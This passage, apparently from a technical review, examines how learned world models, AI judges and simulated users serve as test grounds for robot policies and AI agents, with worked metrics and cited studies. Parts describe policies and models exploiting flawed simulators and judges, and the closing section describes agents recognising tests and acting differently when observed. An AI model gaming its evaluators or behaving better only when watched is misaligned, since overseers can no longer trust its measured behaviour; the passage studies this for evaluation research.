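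Benchmarks also need validation. The widely used Physics-IQ compares generated videos with films of real experiments, and its best-known finding was that realism and physical understanding are largely uncorrelated. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear or incorrect instructions in 69 of the benchmark's 198 test videos, and irrelevant movements that affected the score in 59. After they corrected these faults and revised the scoring, the order of the six models they tested changed in four of the 15 possible pairs, and Wan 2.2 fell from first to third. Measuring physical quantities requires no reference film but introduces other errors. Cui and colleagues show that if a falling ball also drifts away from the camera, a true distance ratio of 4 can appear as 3.67. Their correction for depth reduced the average error in relative depth from 12.5 to 4.6 percent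 on recordings of real balls.

### When a model can do without the true law

A user may reply that a model doesn't have to contain the true law, as long as it is adequate for its purpose. The orbit experiments support this, since the network that fitted ellipses predicted better than the one that represented forces. Work on robot simulators supports it too. In *ProWorld* (2026), success rates in generated video correlated with real ones at 0.95 across 12 combinations of policy and task, without anyone having to show that the model contained the laws of mechanics.

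A model with a wrong picture of the world can still be adequate when the user needs only its predictions, the conditions resemble those in the training data, and someone has tested it over rollouts of the required length. The taxi network trained on shortest routes gives good directions when no roads are closed. A video model that gets the acceleration of falling objects wrong may be good enough for checking whether a robot reaches for the correct cup, but not for timing a catch.

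Predictive accuracy is much weaker evidence when the user wants to know what happens after a change that the training data don't cover. The taxi networks' accuracy on ordinary routes was a poor guide to how they would handle a detour. A model with the wrong structure might still handle such changes, as the random-walk network did, but the user has to test it on them. Accurate predictions are also not enough for discovering or explaining a law, as the five formulas for gravity show.

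Planning is also risky because a planner searches for actions that the model predicts will work, and this search, like the search for images that excite a neuron, tends to find the model's mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this model exploitation. Suppose a planner considers 1,000 sequences of robot actions, only five of which would succeed, and the world model predicts success or failure correctly 98 percent of the time. The model will predict success for about five sequences that work and about 20 that don't. If the planner picks one of these 25 sequences at random, it will fail about four times in five.

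## Learned world models as test grounds for robots

Testing a finished policy demands less of a world model than planning does, because a planner searches for actions the model predicts will work and may find ones for which the prediction is wrong. Testing in a world model could save a lot of human labour. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a policy whose 2,500 real trials took 100 hours of human work. Jeon and colleagues produced RoboWorld's 4,186 test videos in the equivalent of 100 hours on one graphics processor.

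Ma and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. They run several policies on a real robot and record the first image, the instruction, the video and the outcome of each trial.
2. They train the world model on other recordings and hold the test trials back.
3. They run the policies in the world model from the first images of the test trials, in the same kind of loop as RoboWorld.
4. A person or an AI model judges the generated video, and the team compares the verdict with the real outcome.

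Because the policy acts on predicted images, one wrong image can lead to a different action, and errors compound. In an example from *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026), a bowl dissolves into a blob within seconds. Some studies avoid part of this problem by replaying the actions that the policy took in the real trial. Replay tests whether the world model predicts the consequences of given actions. It cannot replace a real test of a new policy, because getting the actions requires running that policy on the robot first.

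### Measuring agreement

Suppose a laboratory tests four policies both on a robot and in a world model.

| Policy | Real success | Success in the world model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 35% | +15 |
| B | 40% | 60% | +20 |
| C | 50% | 55% | +5 |
| D | 80% | 90% | +10 |

Studies usually report one or more of four measures. Below, sᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, and ŝᵢ is its success rate in the world model. K is the number of policies, and m and m̂ are the averages of sᵢ and ŝᵢ over all K policies.

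- **Pearson correlation** (r) measures how closely the points lie to a rising straight line: r = Σ(sᵢ − m)(ŝᵢ − m̂) / √(Σ(sᵢ − m)² × Σ(ŝᵢ − m̂)²). For the table, this is 1,650/√(1,875 × 1,550) = 0.97.
- **Rank correlation** (Spearman's ρ) applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(K(K² − 1)), where d is the difference between a policy's two ranks. The world model swaps B and C, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.
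- **Mean absolute gap** is the average size of the difference between sᵢ and ŝᵢ, ignoring its sign. Here it is (15 + 20 + 5 + 10)/4 = 12.5 points.
- **Mean maximum rank violation** (MMRV) shows how much the ranking mistakes matter. For each policy, find every other policy that the world model puts on the wrong side of it, and take the largest real difference in success among those pairs. Then average over all the policies. B and C each score 0.10 and the others score 0, so the MMRV is 0.05.

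A high correlation does not mean the success rates are right. If a world model halved every real rate in the table, r and ρ would both be 1 and the MMRV would be 0, but the mean absolute gap would be almost 24 points. That model could be used to choose the best of the four policies, but not to decide whether that policy is reliable enough to work unattended.

### What six or eight policies can show

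Four studies from 2026 compare policies in this way. RoboWorld starts from the first images of trials in RoboArena, a shared programme of real-robot tests, and compares its scores with RoboArena's leaderboard. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also takes its policies from RoboArena, and tests a world model, HF-WM, on 90 real sessions per policy. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) and *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) use conventional physics simulators in place of real robots.

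| World model | Policies | Compared with | Robot's actions | Judge | r | Mean gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboWorld | 8 | Real robots | Chosen in predicted scenes | GPT-4o | 0.989 | Scales differ |
| HF-WM | 6 | Real robots | Replayed | GPT-5 | 0.983 | 2.4 |
| PrimeSim | 8 | LIBERO simulator | Chosen in predicted scenes | Trained classifier | 0.99 | 2.8 |
| DreamTrue | 4, in 6 conditions each | RoboTwin 2.0 simulator | Replayed | People | 0.964 | 7.1 |

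With so few policies, the correlations are uncertain. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate 95 percent interval by converting r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which has a standard error of about 1/√(K − 3). For RoboWorld, z is 2.60 and the margin is 1.96/√5 = 0.88, so converting back gives a range for r from 0.94 to 0.998. For HF-WM, with six policies, the range is 0.85 to 0.998. Both results are good evidence of strong agreement, but they cannot show which world model is better. The intervals also assume that the policies are a random sample of all policies, but some of RoboArena's are closely related. The two studies probably share several policies, so their results are not fully independent.

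A high correlation is easier to reach when the policies differ widely in skill. If a world model adds random errors with a standard deviation of e to success rates whose standard deviation is s, r will be about s/√(s² + e²). With errors of 5 points, r is 0.98 when s is 25 points, but only 0.71 when s is 5. In the invented table, the excellent correlation comes almost entirely from policies A and D. Without them, the two remaining policies are in the wrong order and r is −1.

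PrimeSim's eight policies had success rates from 29.3 to 85.0 percent. Developers often need to choose between two recent versions of the same policy, whose success rates may differ by only a few points. A correlation across such unequal policies is weak evidence that the world model can identify the better of two similar ones.

#### Why replay makes agreement easier

HF-WM's mean gap of 2.4 points is smaller than we would expect between two independent sets of real trials. If a policy's true success rate is 50 percent, two sets of 90 trials will differ by about 6 points on average by chance. HF-WM could do better because it predicted the same 90 sessions, with the same starting scenes and actions, so most of the chance variation was common to both results.

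The replayed actions also contain clues about what happened. A robot that drops a cup may go back for it, while one that has grasped it may carry it steadily to the shelf. Because the policy chose these movements after seeing the real outcome, a world model could use them to guess that outcome without predicting the physics of the grasp. After the first image, RoboWorld's policies saw only generated ones, so their actions could not contain such clues. RoboWorld's correlation is therefore more relevant to someone who wants to test a new policy without a robot.

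Tu and colleagues report an MMRV of only 0.002, all of it from one pair of policies that the world model rated equal. Their real results differed by one success in 90, so confusing them would make almost no difference to a user. The usual program counts such a tie against only one of the two policies, which gives (1/90)/6.

#### Moving the test to new surroundings

Jeon and colleagues also edited 175 of their starting images to put the robots in eight unusual places, including a spacecraft, a mine and an operating room. After removing bad edits, they had 746 starting conditions. The policies' scores under these conditions had a correlation of 0.970 with those on the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard. Nobody ran the robots in a real spacecraft or mine, so the result shows only that changing the background hardly altered the ranking inside the world model. Unfamiliar surroundings might disrupt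 the policies on real robots in ways that the model doesn't capture, and the high correlation would then reflect a fault in the model.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team has better evidence on this point. It compared its simulator, built on the video model Veo, with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on five tasks for a two-armed robot. The team included scenes with new objects, backgrounds and distractions to check whether the simulator predicted how such changes affect the policies.

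### False successes and underrated policies

When a robot's gripper misses an object and rises empty, world models tend to generate video in which the object rises with it. Li and colleagues attribute this mistake to the training recordings, most of which show people guiding robots through successful demonstrations. A network trained mostly on successful grasps has little chance to learn what happens after a miss.

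They measured the problem on three two-handed tasks: hitting a block with a hammer, passing a block between hands, and placing a pair of shoes. Four policies each attempted 60 fixed starting scenes in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator. The team then replayed the 240 action sequences in two world models, DreamTrue and the older Ctrl-World. Annotators who didn't know which model had made a video judged whether the task succeeded.

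| | Success in the video, of 96 real successes | Success in the video, of 144 real failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ctrl-World | 83 | 26 |
| DreamTrue | 85 | 12 |

"Real" outcomes here are those in the RoboTwin simulator. Ctrl-World wrongly showed 18 percent of real failures as successes, against 8 percent for DreamTrue. On average, Ctrl-World overestimated the policies' success rates by 5.4 percentage points and DreamTrue by only 0.4. DreamTrue's average error is low because its 12 false successes nearly cancel out its 11 missed ones, but it still got 23 of the 240 outcomes wrong.

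These mistakes affect weak and strong policies differently. Let f be the share of failures that the video shows as successes, and let u be the share of successes that it shows as failures. The expected success rate in the world model is then

ŝ = s(1 − u) + (1 − s)f = f + (1 − u − f)s.

Suppose f is 0.2 and u is 0.1. A policy that succeeds 10 percent of the time scores 27 percent, because it has many failures that can turn into successes. A policy that succeeds 90 percent of the time scores 83 percent. If the two error rates were the same for every policy, the scores would fall on a straight line and the correlation would still be 1. The mean absolute gap would still reveal the errors.

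In practice, the error rates vary. Ctrl-World's results followed the line ŝ = 0.087 + 0.919s, where s is the real success rate and ŝ is the world model's estimate. It therefore gave a success rate of about 9 percent to a policy that always failed and about 100 percent to one that always succeeded. This means it overestimated success in the hardest conditions and was about right in the easy ones.

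Davies and colleagues found the opposite problem at the top of the scale. As a baseline for PrimeSim, they used a public video model that its makers had adapted to the same simulated tasks. It underrated the three strongest policies:

| Success in the LIBERO simulator | Estimate by the baseline model |
|---|---|
| 79.0% | 67.0% |
| 82.0% | 69.3% |
| 85.0% | 66.7% |

The baseline put the best policy last of the three. The simulator results are close enough that chance may have affected their order, but errors of 12 to 18 points are too large for chance to explain with 300 starting scenes. The baseline still had a correlation of 0.91 over all eight policies. It was worst at picking the best version of a policy, but someone who saw only that correlation might trust it to do so.

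PrimeSim ranked all eight policies correctly and stayed within 7 points of the simulator for each. Its advantage in correlation is less certain, because the baseline's correlation of 0.91 has a 95 percent interval of about 0.57 to 0.98, which overlaps with PrimeSim's interval. PrimeSim's smaller mean gap from the simulator, 2.8 points against the baseline's 8.3, is stronger evidence in its favor.

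#### Teaching a world model about failure

A laboratory could reduce false successes by recording many more failed attempts, but that takes robot time. Li et al. and Tu et al. instead altered the actions in existing recordings, for example by changing the gripper's final position or making the gripper reopen. No recording shows what the altered actions would have led to, so the teams could not train the model by comparing its video with a real one. They generated several videos for each altered action and rewarded the model for the more plausible ones, since some errors, such as a floating object, are recognizable without knowing the real outcome.

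After this training, the share of DreamTrue's videos with faulty interactions between the robot and objects fell from 48 to 6 percent, according to annotators who examined 160 altered action sequences. A rival model, GE-Sim 2.0, had such faults in 7.5 percent of its videos, a difference too small to show which model is better.

Tu and colleagues checked whether the robot in generated videos follows its commands as well in failed attempts as in successful ones. A separate network estimated the robot's actions from each video, and they measured how far these estimates were from the commanded actions. OSCAR, the best of the rival models at following commands, had an error of 0.445 for successful attempts and 0.712 for failed ones. HF-WM's error was almost the same for both, at 0.328 and 0.336. A test using only successful attempts would have missed most of OSCAR's problem with following commands.

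### Checking the judge

A person or a program has to judge whether the robot succeeded in each generated video, and a wrong judgment has the same effect on the final score as a wrong video. People are too slow to judge thousands of videos, so most studies use an AI model that can interpret images.

Jeon and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with human scores on about 100 RoboWorld videos. GPT-4o's scores were roughly one point higher out of five, and it sometimes reported success or near-success when nothing in the scene had changed. Adding one point to every policy's average would not change the correlation. But a policy that already averages 4.8 cannot gain a full point, so leniency tends to help weaker policies more and makes the differences between policies look smaller.

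The choice of judge and scoring method also changes the headline figure:

| Scoring method | Pearson correlation with RoboArena |
|---|---|
| Progress score, GPT-4o | 0.989 |
| Progress score, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.944 |
| Success or failure only, GPT-4o | 0.901 |
| Success or failure only, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.876 |

With eight policies, the confidence interval for the 0.944 correlation runs from about 0.71 to 0.99, so the difference between the two judges could easily be chance. All four correlations are high, but if Jeon and colleagues chose a scoring method after seeing comparisons like these, the 0.989 partly reflects calibration. Applying the same method to policies that RoboArena adds later would be a fairer test.

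The progress score also gives credit when the world model fails. A video gets 3 points if it breaks down as the robot touches the right object, and 4 if it breaks down after contact. This sensibly avoids penalizing a policy for the simulator's faults, which mostly appear at contact, when objects start to melt or change shape. But a policy can then earn most of the points by reaching for the right object. The high correlation is therefore better evidence that RoboWorld can detect policies that reach for the wrong object than that it can tell a firm grasp from a clumsy one.

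#### Training the judge on human scores

Ma and colleagues studied the judge on a much larger scale. Over 100 teams had entered world models in a public competition. Ma and colleagues took 324,000 short generated segments from the entries and joined them into complete attempts of 20 to 30 segments each. Three people scored every attempt against the real trial:

| Score | Outcome in the video | Quality of the video |
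|---|---|---|
| 3 | Same as in the real trial | Good |
| 2 | Same as in the real trial | Flawed |
| 1 | Different | Good |
| 0 | Different | Broken |

They then trained an AI model to give these scores. On more than 5,000 videos, it matched the human score exactly 87.8 percent of the time and was off by two levels less than 1 percent of the time. Its weighted kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was less impressive at 0.73. Kappa is safer to compare because a judge can get a high percentage just by giving the most common score.

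Training made a large difference. When Ma and colleagues asked an AI model without this training to rate how realistically robots and objects interacted, its ratings correlated at −0.11 with the human scores. Two automatic measures of visual stability did worse, at −0.45 for a steady background and −0.42 for steady textures, because a world model that does not respond to commands and keeps showing the first image has a perfectly steady background. A frozen video is a useful *control model* for testing any scoring method, since a method that rates it highly cannot be measuring what the robot did.

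Human scores are imperfect too. When two of Li and colleagues' annotators looked at the same video, they agreed about interaction faults 87 percent of the time. An automated judge that agrees with one person at that rate may therefore be doing about as well as a second person would.

PrimeSim's judge shows how a small error rate can add up. The judge is a network that classifies single images, and an attempt counts as a success if any one of its images is classified as successful. Suppose a failed attempt has 200 images and the judge misclassifies one such image in a thousand as successful. If these errors are independent, 18 percent of failed attempts will pass. The true figure would be lower because neighbouring images resemble each other, but a judge can still be much less reliable on whole attempts than its accuracy on single images suggests.

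The cleanest way to separate the judge's errors from the world model's is to test the judge first on real videos with known outcomes, where any mistakes must be the judge's. People can then score a sample of generated videos to see whether the judge gets worse when objects lose their shape. Without both checks, a lenient judge could hide the faults of a world model that makes good attempts fail, and the average success rate might be right only because the two errors cancel out.

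### When the standard of truth is another simulator

The PrimeSim and DreamTrue studies treated a physics simulator's results as the truth and never compared policy scores with real robots. One advantage is that the simulator records the exact position of every object, so nobody has to guess whether a block is in the right place. It can also repeat a starting scene perfectly and run thousands of attempts. Davies and colleagues ran eight policies from the same 300 starting scenes, 2,400 attempts in total, which is far more than most laboratories could manage with a robot.

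But such a comparison is closer to substantiation, which is what Trensch and colleagues call the agreement of two programs, than to validation. It shows that the world model can imitate a system of moving objects when the right answer is known. Real objects may bend, slip or stick in ways that the simulator leaves out.

DreamTrue also learned partly from recordings from RoboTwin 2.0, the simulator that later supplied the correct answers. If RoboTwin's objects are too slippery, a world model that has learned to make them too slippery will score better than one that gets the friction right.

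Agreement with a simulator does tell us something about reality if we know how well the simulator itself agrees with real robots. Suppose the world model's scores correlate with the simulator's at a, and the simulator's correlate with real results at b, for the same policies. The correlation between the world model and reality must then lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

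If a is 0.99 and b is 0.7, the range is 0.59 to 0.79. A world model that matches the simulator almost perfectly is therefore about as good a guide to reality as the simulator is.

Davies and colleagues show that PrimeSim generates faithful video of several real robots, but they say its use as a simulator for physical hardware is not yet established. They consider this their most important limitation.

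### Policies trained inside the world model

Training a policy inside a world model lets a robot practise thousands of times without breaking anything. But a model that ranks existing policies correctly may still be unreliable for training new ones. The ranking test covered only the situations that the existing policies got into, and training changes which situations come up.

Suppose a robot can pick up a cup in two ways. A careful grasp works 60 percent of the time, both in reality and in the world model. A careless grasp works 10 percent of the time in reality but 80 percent in the model, where the cup tends to stick to the gripper. Existing policies use the careless grasp in one attempt out of 20.

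| | Success in the world model | Real success |
|---|---|---|
| Existing policy (5% careless grasps) | 61% | 57.5% |
| Policy trained in the world model (100% careless grasps) | 80% | 10% |

A test on existing policies would find a gap of 3.5 points, which most users would accept. Training then rewards the careless grasp because it works more often in the model, so the policy shifts to it. The gap is now 70 points, although the world model hasn't changed. In Parker's terms, the model was adequate for ranking the existing policies but not for training new ones.

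David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber measured a gap of this kind in *World Models* (2018). They trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs and scores a point for each time step survived. A setting called temperature controlled how random the model's predictions were. At a low temperature of 0.1, the agent averaged 2,086 in the model but only 193 in the real game, about the same as random play. The model's monsters had stopped firing, so the agent never needed to learn to dodge. In other runs, agents found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing. Raising the temperature to 1.15 made the model harder to survive in and harder to exploit, and the agent scored 918 in the model and 1,092 in the real game.

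Davies and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with PrimeSim. They took a policy that had learned from demonstrations and trained it further by trial and error for 200 steps, using only generated videos and the image classifier's outputs.

| | Before training | After training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in PrimeSim | 60.1% | 71.9% | 11.8 |
| Success in the LIBERO simulator | 61.7% | 73.2% | 11.5 |

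If the policy had learned to exploit PrimeSim's errors, the success rate in the first row would have risen more than the one in the second. The gains were almost equal, so there is no sign of exploitation. But the training was deliberately short, and exploitation tends to grow as a policy gets more chances to find a model's weak points. A longer run could repeat this comparison at intervals and stop once the two success rates begin to diverge. On a physical robot, the comparisons would require some real trials during training.

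A milder use of a world model is to choose among actions that an existing policy proposes. Tu and colleagues had a policy generate four short action sequences at each decision, predicted the result of each with HF-WM, and carried out the one that a separate scoring model rated highest. With only four options, all from the same policy, the search is less likely to find an action that exploits the model. The benefit was also small. Success on 90 simulated tasks rose from 27.8 to 30.0 percent, or two more successes if the policy tried each task once.

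Judges can be exploited too, as Tu and colleagues found while training HF-WM. When the only reward was an AI model's judgment of whether a video looked physically plausible, the world model tended to generate scenes in which almost nothing moved, or in which the robot moved plausibly but ignored its commands. Both are easy ways to avoid physical mistakes. The error in following commands rose from 0.355 to 0.381, but fell to 0.332 when the team added a second reward for matching the commanded actions.

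## Simulated users and simulated settings in tests of AI agents

A test such as τ-bench simulates the customer. The agent cannot see the customer's written goal, such as returning one item from an order. It has a policy document that sets out what it may do for customers, and tools for searching and changing the shop's or airline's database. When the customer ends the conversation, a scoring program checks the final database and the agent's messages.

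### One request from two customers

In one retail task, Zhou and colleagues had a person and GPT-4o each play a customer who wants to return an air purifier. Both made the request to the same agent, which asked for a name, a postcode and, if possible, an order number.

The person typed only a name and a postcode. The agent could not verify them and asked again, so the person tried a username. When the agent asked which order it was, the person wasn't sure. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave the name and postcode in full sentences and explained that it did not remember the order number. The agent found the order immediately. GPT-4o then confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message and thanked the agent. The person sent eight messages in total, and GPT-4o sent three.

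GPT-4o's conversation hardly tests whether the agent can recover from a failed search or help someone who gives vague answers. Suppose each request needs four details. Once it has all four, agent A completes 70 percent of requests and agent B completes 80 percent. When a detail is missing, A gets it 95 percent of the time and B 85 percent.

| | Customer volunteers all four details | Customer volunteers none |
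|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 70% | 0.70 × 0.95⁴ = 57% |
| Agent B | 80% | 0.80 × 0.85⁴ = 42% |

A simulated customer who volunteers everything would overrate both agents and favour the one that does worse with reticent people.

### Thirty-one simulators and 451 people

Zhou and colleagues kept the agent (GPT-5.2), the 165 tasks and the scoring program the same and changed only the customer. They compared their 451 participants with 31 language models: 18 commercial models, nine with public weights, and four trained specifically to imitate users or write like people.

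The agent completed 63.6 percent of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and completed 77.8 percent with the most favourable one. The human figure comes from 495 conversations and has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance does not explain the 14-point gap. Picking the highest of many results does exaggerate the gap a little.

The simulated customers also wrote differently:

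| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulators also tended to give more information early and rarely accused the agent of anything. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents. This is plausible, but the study did not test which of the differences raises the success rate. A follow-up could start to test this by changing only how much a single simulator reveals in its first message. The counts are rough because they come from word lists. A customer who writes "instead" counts as changing approach, even if the word only describes exchanging one product for another.

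The comparison may understate the gap. The team used GPT-5 to check whether each participant had played the role properly, and kept only the conversations that passed. In a trial on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that one researcher had accepted. If it tends to reject people who stray from the script, the remaining participants are easier customers than the full group.

Replacing the simulator with people also exposed a problem with the scoring program that even a perfectly realistic simulated customer would not fix. Of the conversations that the program marked as failures, participants rated 70.6 percent as successful. Of those it passed, they rated 33 percent as unsuccessful or only partly successful. The program may be right in some of these cases, because a customer cannot see the database and may not notice that the agent has returned the wrong item. But the program accepts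 only one final state, and it gives a correct refusal, which may disappoint the customer, the same pass as a completed request.

Asking the simulated customer to rate the agent doesn't solve the problem either. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by 55 percent of the rating scale's length, but was slightly stricter about whether the agent had completed the task.

### Errors on hard and moderate tasks

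*Lost in Simulation* used fewer tasks and a wider range of people. The study first ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times, with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and grouped the tasks by the number of successful runs, from none to five. It then selected three tasks from each of the six groups. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each attempted four of these 18 tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

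The agent succeeded 45.2 percent of the time with participants in the United States, compared with 50 percent in the simulated runs. The difference was only about 5 points because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On the hardest tasks, where every simulated run had failed, the agent succeeded with 30.8 percent of people. On moderate tasks, where 60 percent of simulated runs had succeeded, it succeeded with 39.0 percent.

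To stop such errors cancelling out, the study uses the *expected calibration error*:

ECE = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

At difficulty level i, hᵢ is the success rate with people, sᵢ is the success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. For participants in the United States, the ECE was 15.1 points.

Part of the error on the hardest tasks comes from how the team chose the tasks. A task with a true success rate of 20 percent has a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks at the bottom level were probably there by bad luck. Five new simulated runs would have produced some successes too. But bad luck does not explain the error on the moderate tasks. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same pair of models succeeded 67.8 percent of the time, so new runs of tasks at the 60 percent level should have stayed near 60 percent or risen slightly.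 The small number of tasks may be a better explanation, because with only three at each level, a single unusual task could produce much of the 21-point gap.

Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9 percent of the failures with simulated users, but only 24.5 percent of those with people. The customer was the main cause of 62.2 percent of the failures with people, for instance because they misunderstood something or carried out only part of the instructions. A developer who studied only simulated conversations might focus on the agent's own mistakes and do too little to help it deal with confused customers.

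### Differences between groups of speakers

In the United States, the study compared White participants who mostly speak Standard American English with Black participants who mostly speak African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary. Participants in the other countries were all aged 18 to 34.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
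| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

After adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, the researchers found that the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high for speakers of Standard American English as for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the odds were about 3.5 times as high, although this comparison includes only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. Dialect and race coincide in this design, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the difference is due to the wording of the messages. The differences between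 countries were not statistically significant.

The study's claim that simulated users represent some groups better than others is less certain than the difference in success rates. Random variation increases the ECE because the formula ignores the sign of each error. A group of 40 people produces only about 27 conversations at each difficulty level, so even with a perfect simulator, the measured success rate at a level would typically be off by as much as 8 points. The gap between an ECE of 13.0 for young speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 for young Indians is therefore weak evidence. The gap between the two American dialects is better supported because the groups were larger. In any case, a single simulated customer gives only one success rate, which cannot match two groups whose rates differ by 11 points.

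### Which conclusions carry over to people

An agent's absolute success rate with simulated users does not carry over to people, nor do the causes of its failures or a claim that it serves all groups equally well. Zhou and colleagues think simulators are still useful for broad comparisons between agents. If a simulator raises every agent's score by a similar amount, the ranking stays the same, just as a world model that halves the success rate of every robot policy still ranks the policies correctly.

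However, the participants in each study met only one agent, so neither study could check a simulator's ranking of agents against results with people. Agents A and B above show how a ranking could reverse. A large lead is more likely than a small one to hold up with people, provided that all the agents were tested with the same simulator. *Lost in Simulation* kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent scored 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a developer could gain about nine points by switching simulators without improving the agent.

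Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents in simulation first, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard ones. Developers should report whether the agents' ranking stays the same. They can also use the human results to correct the simulated scores statistically.

Coarse conclusions from simulated users may carry over to real people better than detailed ones. For *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to shop with Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, then gave each person's profile to a language model, which repeated the tasks as that person's "digital twin". The twins matched the people well on whether to buy anything, with an F1 score of 0.9 out of 1. This score combines how often the person also bought something when the twin did with how often the twin also bought something when the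 person did. But only about 2 percent of pairs chose the same product.

Both figures need a comparison. A twin that always bought something would also score 0.9 if 82 percent of the shoppers had made a purchase, so the score means little without that baseline. A person who repeated the task a week later might also choose a different product. Having some participants shop twice would show how much agreement to expect.

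### Attempts to build better simulated users

Zhou and colleagues score realism with an index from 0 to 100, the average of six parts. Four describe the customer's behaviour: style, the amount of information given, requests for clarification, and reactions to errors. The fifth measures agreement with people's ratings of the agent, and the sixth is 100 minus the ECE in points. If M is the simulator's value on a behavioural measure and H is the value for people, the score on that measure is

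100 × 2 × min(M, H)/(M + H).

For GPT-4o's politeness, this is 200 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. On the full index, groups of people scored 92.7 when the team compared them with one another, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Outside the GPT series, stronger models were not reliably more realistic. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the later and more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7.

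Training models to imitate people did not help in this study. The four models trained this way scored between 46.9 and 67.2, and one sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent. The tested agent succeeded less often with these models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the models' difficulty in following a complicated role. Three of the four have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about how the same training would affect a larger model.

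The team also tested GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks with better instructions, which told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors.

| | People | GPT-5-mini, usual instructions | GPT-5-mini, new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Uncertain messages | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Emotional messages | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
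| ECE (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| Realism index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The new instructions made the simulator less polite but also less realistic overall, and a worse guide to the agent's success rate. *Lost in Simulation* also found mixed effects. Limiting the simulated customer's politeness lowered the ECE by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer a typical name and a home city lowered the ECE by 7.9 points for Indian participants but raised it by 8.6 for Kenyan ones. Chance could account for much of this, because there were so few conversations per group.

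#### Seeming human and giving the same result

A simulated user can be hard to tell from a person and still produce the wrong test result. The reverse is also possible, as some of the scores from Zhou and colleagues show:

| Customer | Style | Reactions to errors | ECE (points) | Realism index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another group of people | 87.4 | 93.5 | 8.1 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 87.6 | 11.9 | 76.0 |
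| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 88.1 | 17.2 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4 | 43.6 | 8.6 | 61.9 |

GPT-5.1 reacts to errors much as people do, but the agent's success rates with it are 17 points off on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash behaves much less like a person, yet it predicts the agent's success rates almost as well as a second group of people does. Gemini 2.5 Flash is therefore the better choice for estimating a success rate, despite its lower index, while GPT-5.1 is better for generating examples of how customers complain.

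The good match for Gemini 2.5 Flash might still not hold with a different agent. A simulator that gives away too much information but often misreads its instructions might produce the right success rate because the two faults cancel out. They would no longer do so with an agent that is better at correcting misunderstandings. The low ECE is also one of the best among 31 simulators, so it may be partly luck. Comparing the same simulator with people again, using a different agent, would address both doubts.

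### When the agent can tell that it is in a test

Unlike a simulated piece of cortex, an AI agent based on a language model can recognise that it is in a simulation and behave differently. It may notice that a company does not exist or that a colleague writes like a chatbot, and comment on it. Such clues are hard to remove. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran an agent in a closed test environment. According to the institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, the agent worked out who was operating it and identified the institute by name, despite initial countermeasures.

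Let b be the share of test runs in which the agent treats the setting as fake. Let f be its rate of harmful actions when it does so, and r its rate when it treats the setting as real. The test then measures

b × f + (1 − b) × r.

The same formula gives the rate in real use, but b is usually different there. In the table, agents treat the setting as fake in 80 percent of test runs and 1 percent of real ones.

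| | f | r | Rate in the test | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that behaves better when it suspects a test | 1% | 10% | 2.8% | 9.9% |
| Agent that behaves worse when it suspects a test | 40% | 2% | 32.4% | 2.4% |

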